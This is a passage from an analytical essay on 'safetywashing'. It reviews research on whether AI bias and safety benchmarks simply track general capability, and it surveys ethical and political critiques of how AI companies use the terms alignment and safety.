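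Defenders of bias work replied that anyone who wants AI to be harmless in the future should probably learn to make it harmless now. They also pointed out that the comparison with greenwashing is imperfect, because people can measure a company's carbon emissions but nobody knows the right way to make advanced AI safe. So "safetywashing" could easily become an insult for any approach the speaker dislikes.

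Part of the disagreement is about developers' motives, which outsiders can rarely tell apart. One developer might reduce sexist output to learn how to control more capable systems, and another because sexism matters. A third might find extinction risk too difficult and choose bias because it gives them something to do. A fourth might find the arguments about extinction weak, work on current harms instead, and sincerely call that work safety.

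Outsiders can check what a developer claims. The researchers who built SHIFT said openly that their gender classifier was practice for overseeing chatbots, so it would be unfair to accuse them of safetywashing. A company would deserve that charge if it cited a lower gender-bias score as evidence that its model was less likely to escape human control.

### Ren and colleagues' test

The charge is easier to test when it concerns general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which shares its title with the LessWrong post, examines whether better scores on safety benchmarks mainly reflect greater general capability. If so, a company could train a larger model in the usual way and advertise the result as progress on safety.

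They began with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics, reading and medical knowledge. They put these in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then found the combination of tests on which the models differed most. If PC₁ is the list of weights for that combination, the capability score of model i is

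capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single score captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. The researchers then compared the models' order by capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. If there are n models, no ties, and a difference of dᵢ between the two ranks of model i, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a bias benchmark. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 4, so Spearman's ρ is 0.8, or 80%. If the models ranked 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 on the bias benchmark instead, the sum would be 26 and ρ would be −30%.

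Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias | −37.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Bias | 28.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias | 33.2% |
| Winogender | Bias | 75.6% |
| BBQ, unambiguous questions | Bias | 76.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Alignment with human preferences | 62.1% |
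| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Scalable oversight | 77.7% |
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 88.8% |

The two kinds of BBQ question gave very different results. An ambiguous question doesn't contain enough information to choose between two people, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that chooses one of them may be following a stereotype. An unambiguous question contains the answer, so a model that reads well will usually get it right. BBQ includes unambiguous questions for comparison, but Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on them as a measure of safety.

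Ren and colleagues concluded that the main bias benchmarks were generally not prone to safetywashing. The alignment and scalable oversight benchmarks were much more prone to it. A company that wanted to present a more capable model as a safer one would have found its human preference score more useful than its CrowS-Pairs score. The results are also evidence against the idea that bias will disappear by itself as models improve, because more capable models tended to do somewhat worse on BBQ's ambiguous questions.

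A benchmark can have a low correlation with capabilities and still be bad, since one that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero. Improvements on a highly correlated benchmark can also be real. If a model stops calling a male nurse "she" because it reads more carefully, its users benefit. Developers can also apply a debiasing method to one model and compare its scores before and after, which largely removes the effect of differences in capability. Ren and colleagues accept that this can work but think researchers too often ignore rules like this once a benchmark becomes popular.

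The test also doesn't answer the original criticism, because CrowS-Pairs could measure something quite separate from capability and still provide no information about the risk of extinction.

Ren and colleagues suggest three causes of safetywashing: people assume that anything from a safety team is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers want grants. They don't measure how common each cause is. The first fits the history of InstructGPT, which counted as alignment work partly because OpenAI's Alignment team helped build it. The third has less support in the case of bias research, since the alignment funds described earlier mostly pay for work on other subjects.

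### Newer tests of the benchmarks

The favourable verdict on bias benchmarks needs a qualification. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and asked whether benchmarks for the same subject ranked the models similarly. To check whether a bias benchmark might really be measuring reasoning, they calculated

average |ρ| with reasoning benchmarks − average |ρ| with other bias benchmarks

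The vertical bars mean that the sign of each correlation doesn't matter. If the result is positive, the benchmark behaves more like a test of reasoning. The result was positive for accuracy on BBQ, which is often the only bias measure companies report when they release a model. A company could truthfully report a higher score and mislead readers who thought it meant the model stereotyped less.

Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks for the same subject often agreed only weakly. The benchmarks could all still be sound, because "bias" covers several things, and a test of hiring decisions could rank the same models differently from a test of pronouns. But weak agreement gives a company a choice of tests, and an outsider may not know how many the company tried before choosing which result to publish.

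Tests for dangerous behaviour by AI agents have similar problems. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), one benchmark asked models to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records were unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

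F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π = 0.527, that is 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also found that the link with capability depended on the scoring method. A score that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly labelled safe had a correlation of only 0.16, down from 0.85 when the researchers had tested just nine models. The percentages in the table above come from older models, so they may have changed. A company that wants to show progress on bias should report the correlation for current models and for the exact score it uses.

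### Aligned for whom, and at what cost?

The objection from AI ethics starts with a question from LaCroix: is a system aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up for it? Engineers can't answer this with benchmarks. They can train a system to pursue a chosen objective, but their methods don't give them the authority to decide whose interests should take priority. LaCroix therefore thinks that treating alignment as an engineering problem hides a political decision.

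He expects the difficulty to grow as models become more general and companies use them more widely, affecting more kinds of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, had a narrow goal and few people with conflicting interests in it, whereas many people have conflicting interests in a chatbot that screens job applicants, advises patients and writes children's stories. Correcting a bias can also harm the people it is meant to help. For example, a company that collects more data about a marginalised group to make its training set representative may expose that group to more monitoring.

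One reply is that people who disagree about values can still agree on a fair procedure. A city could let residents, police and courts decide together how to use a crime-prediction system, and everyone might accept the outcome as legitimate. LaCroix thinks this would help, but arrest records would remain a poor measure of crime, and residents might still be unable to check what the system was doing. Another reply is that no procedure can replace engineering. A perfectly representative committee could agree that the CoinRun agent should get the coin, and the agent would still run past it. LaCroix accepts this and presents his account as an addition to technical work.

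Earlier evidence supports him on bias. The fairness measures conflict, so somebody has to choose between them, and the judges in Kentucky showed that decisions can become less equal without any change in the algorithm. His argument is weaker against work to prevent extinction. Almost everyone has an interest in not being killed, so "for whom?" is easy to answer there, although people still disagree about how much to sacrifice to reduce the risk. This difference gives Yudkowsky another reason to use separate names.

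LaCroix goes further and says that measuring degrees of misalignment is impossible in principle when the objective is complex enough. That may be true of a single score for everything people want from a chatbot, but an auditor can still measure a particular failure, such as a gap in interview rates between equally qualified men and women.

### Alignment with what companies can sell

In *Autocompleting inequality* (Journal of Digital Social Research, 2025), Zajko argues that when companies say they are aligning a model with human values, they are mainly making it safe to sell. For-profit companies build the leading chatbots and decide which outputs to correct, and offensive output threatens their business. In 2016, Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay after users got it to produce racist and sexist messages.

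The evidence comes mostly from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI's instructions to the people who labelled text for InstructGPT covered discrimination against ten protected classes, such as race, sex, age and disability. Zajko notes that discussions of AI bias usually leave out inequality between economic classes, and that developers pay little or no attention to social divisions specific to poorer countries.

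When OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 3 in 2023, it described a method of rewriting users' requests so that the pictures would show a wider range of people. It illustrated the method with portraits of a veterinarian from before and after the change. In August 2024, Zajko requested the same portrait 40 times and got pictures like the "before" ones, with consistently white veterinarians. Zajko considers it possible that OpenAI wanted to avoid a controversy like the backlash against Google's Gemini six months before the experiment, but can't establish this from the pictures and doesn't present the experiment as a full audit.

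A correction can be worthwhile even if the company's motives are bad. An applicant who gets a fair hearing benefits whether the company cared about fairness or feared a scandal, and Zajko is somewhat reassured that commercial pressure now works against stereotypes. Anti-discrimination law, rather than profit, could also explain a company's choice of groups, since it covers race, sex, age and disability much more consistently than economic class.

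The objection is stronger as a warning about the future. A company that reduces stereotypes because customers dislike them may stop when customers want something else. The US government's neutrality test for the models it buys already gives vendors a reason to reconsider some bias corrections. Experiments by Bouchouchi and colleagues partly support Zajko's description of the results as superficial, because fine-tuning left much of the gender bias inside the models.

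### Whose harm counts as catastrophic?

Silva and Oduro make a similar complaint about companies' safety frameworks, most of which have no threshold for discrimination. If a company can call a model safe and sell it even though the model systematically disadvantages Black people, then in choosing what to treat as a catastrophe, the company is also choosing whose harm matters enough to stop a product.

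A company could answer that the dangers its framework covers, such as biological weapons, differ in kind from discrimination. A pandemic can kill millions within months and nobody can undo the deaths, whereas a court can order an employer to change a hiring screen and compensate the applicants.

But a small bias can have large effects if many employers use the same model. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. If employers used a model with that bias to judge 10 million applications from Black candidates, those applications would lead to about 212,000 fewer interviews than the same number from equally qualified White candidates. An individual employer might not notice. Later models often had a bias in the other direction, which could do harm on the same scale to other people.

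Whether 212,000 lost interviews are a catastrophe depends on one's values. Silva and Oduro are right that companies make this judgment when they write their frameworks, and NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks show that a company can include discrimination. But the complaint doesn't show that a framework is the best place for it. A bias test that managers had to act on before every release would give applicants the same protection without being part of a framework.

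### Can fairness tools help companies avoid regulation?

Critics make a similar objection to fairness tools. Governments are more likely to regulate when an industry seems to be ignoring a problem. A company that buys or builds a fairness tool can show that it is doing something, and it can usually choose the measure of success. It may then persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary while doing little for the people its system is used to judge.

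Zajko cites 2019 research that fits this pattern, in which Metcalf, Moss and boyd found that Silicon Valley companies pursued ethics partly to "avoid downside risk". The pattern also fits the earlier examples of AI companies that asked for both collaboration on safety and limited regulation, and of hiring-software vendors that advertise their bias audits.

However, regulators need the same tools, because a law against biased hiring screens is hard to enforce unless somebody can measure the bias. A company that sells fairness tools may also gain from regulation, as Aligned AI might have from the debiasing requirement its founders asked policymakers to consider. The charge therefore applies better to companies that use or sell hiring systems than to a small vendor of bias tools.

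The evidence so far also includes no clear case of a fairness tool stopping a law. Companies have a reason to use fairness tools this way, as critics charge, but showing that it happens would take evidence such as a lobbyist citing a bias audit and a legislator dropping a requirement because of it.

### The case for one field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the separation itself does harm. They argue that a good definition of AI safety should explain what existing safety research has in common and help reduce the harm AI causes. Defining safety as preventing catastrophe fails the first test, because most technical safety research uses current models and has no special connection with catastrophe. For example, they say that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from.

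Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the narrow definition also does badly on the second test, because funders would automatically give low priority to useful work on other harms. Two papers could report nearly the same experiments, and only the one that claimed a connection with future systems would count as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would instead judge every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent. They would also have researchers on bias and catastrophe publish in the same places, and would end the separation of ethics and safety teams in AI companies.

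Yudkowsky's side could object that catastrophic risk would then lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would keep its place if it deserved one, though they suspect it does not. Someone who thinks AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone will disagree, and a shared definition won't resolve that. A shared committee might also favour harms that are easier to measure. It could compare two hiring tools by the number of unfair rejections each prevents, but it has no similar figure for a project that might slightly reduce the risk of extinction.

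Their proposal would still leave out part of AI ethics. They acknowledge that questions about power and legitimacy have little to do with reducing harm, and that the same may be true of some research on fairness. If a city used an accurate and unbiased system to allocate housing without consulting the residents, they could reasonably object even if nobody ended up worse off. Merging the two fields under the name of safety would not settle LaCroix's question about who decides.

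Merging teams inside a company also takes more than a shared definition. Albergotti reported that Google had moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team. Such a move could give ethics researchers more influence over products or leave them less time for their own work, depending on the combined team's budget and authority.

### How often the two fields engage with each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how far the fields already take account of each other. They collected 3,555 papers, with 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 from AI safety researchers and laboratories. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna then gave each available paper two scores from 1 to 4. One was for engagement, or how seriously the paper discussed the other field's positions. The other was for integration, or how far it combined the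 concerns of both fields. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four types:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Coexistence: 72 papers |
| High engagement | Confrontation: 32 papers | Bridging: 59 papers |

A bridging paper might use preference training, a method from safety research, to study whose values a model should follow. A confrontational paper might argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. A coexisting paper raises both fields' concerns without discussing their disagreements. Disengagement accounted for 95.4% of the papers.

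That figure may overstate how hostile the split is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a low score shows only that a paper didn't discuss them. Someone writing about how to detect rare errors may have had no reason to.

The scoring also gives a paper a low integration score of 2 if it borrows a method from the other field "purely as methodology," so a paper that used a technique from research on chatbot refusals to remove gender bias could count as disengaged. The study is therefore evidence about arguments between the fields, but it cannot test the claim that they share methods.

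The scores are also somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and their initial agreement with the AI model was modest (kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). They then read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. These later figures are less independent, so the exact counts of the rare types are uncertain.

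Confrontational papers, which reject the other field's approach outright, made up 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers. The rate was more than four times as high in ethics, which gives a little support to Yudkowsky's complaint about scorn, but almost all ethics papers were not confrontational. People may be ruder on social media than at conferences.

The two fields engaged with each other most often over what values AI systems should follow, and hardly at all over technical robustness, meaning how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs. About 20% of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness, compared with none of the bridging or confrontational ones. Papers that engaged with the other field also mentioned discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers did, but were less likely to work on methods for reducing it, though this second pattern could be due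 to chance. Together, the patterns suggest that researchers who discuss both fields spend more time on values and governance than on the kind of technical problem that spurious cues and wrongly learned goals have in common.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the fields work together on particular problems, without requiring researchers to merge into one community or agree about politics. Their best example is the interaction between safeguards. Earlier research found that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. The filters that misclassify harmless Nigerian Pidgin as abuse are a similar case. If a safety team and a fairness team tested such a filter separately, each might miss part of the problem, which is a good reason to work together whatever the work is called.

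They also warn that cooperation can be superficial. A company may cite the other field's concerns for cover without changing its methods or priorities.

### Where the critics agree

The two groups of critics hold similar views on that last point. Ren and colleagues complain that companies present capability gains as safety gains. Zajko says AI developers benefit from the ambiguity of "AI safety". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 163 papers more closely, and about three-quarters of those from each field dealt with what evidence people should require before accepting claims about safety.

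Suppose a vendor advertises a hiring assistant as "aligned" because it passes a test of gender bias. Yudkowsky would point out that the test has no bearing on extinction. Ren and colleagues would ask whether the score had improved by more than greater model capability would explain. LaCroix would ask whether the assistant was aligned with the employer or with the applicants, and Zajko would ask who had decided which groups to test. All of them could accept the test result and still conclude that the vendor had claimed too much.

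The critics would propose different remedies. Yudkowsky wants separate names, Ren and colleagues want benchmarks that don't simply track general capability, and LaCroix wants institutions that let affected people challenge a system's objectives. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give a reason to doubt that separate names would be enough. A company could define safety as preventing future catastrophes, talk about it constantly and still resist effective rules. Using "alignment" narrowly wouldn't prevent exaggerated claims either, since the two scalable oversight benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined tracked general capability more closely than any of their bias benchmarks did.
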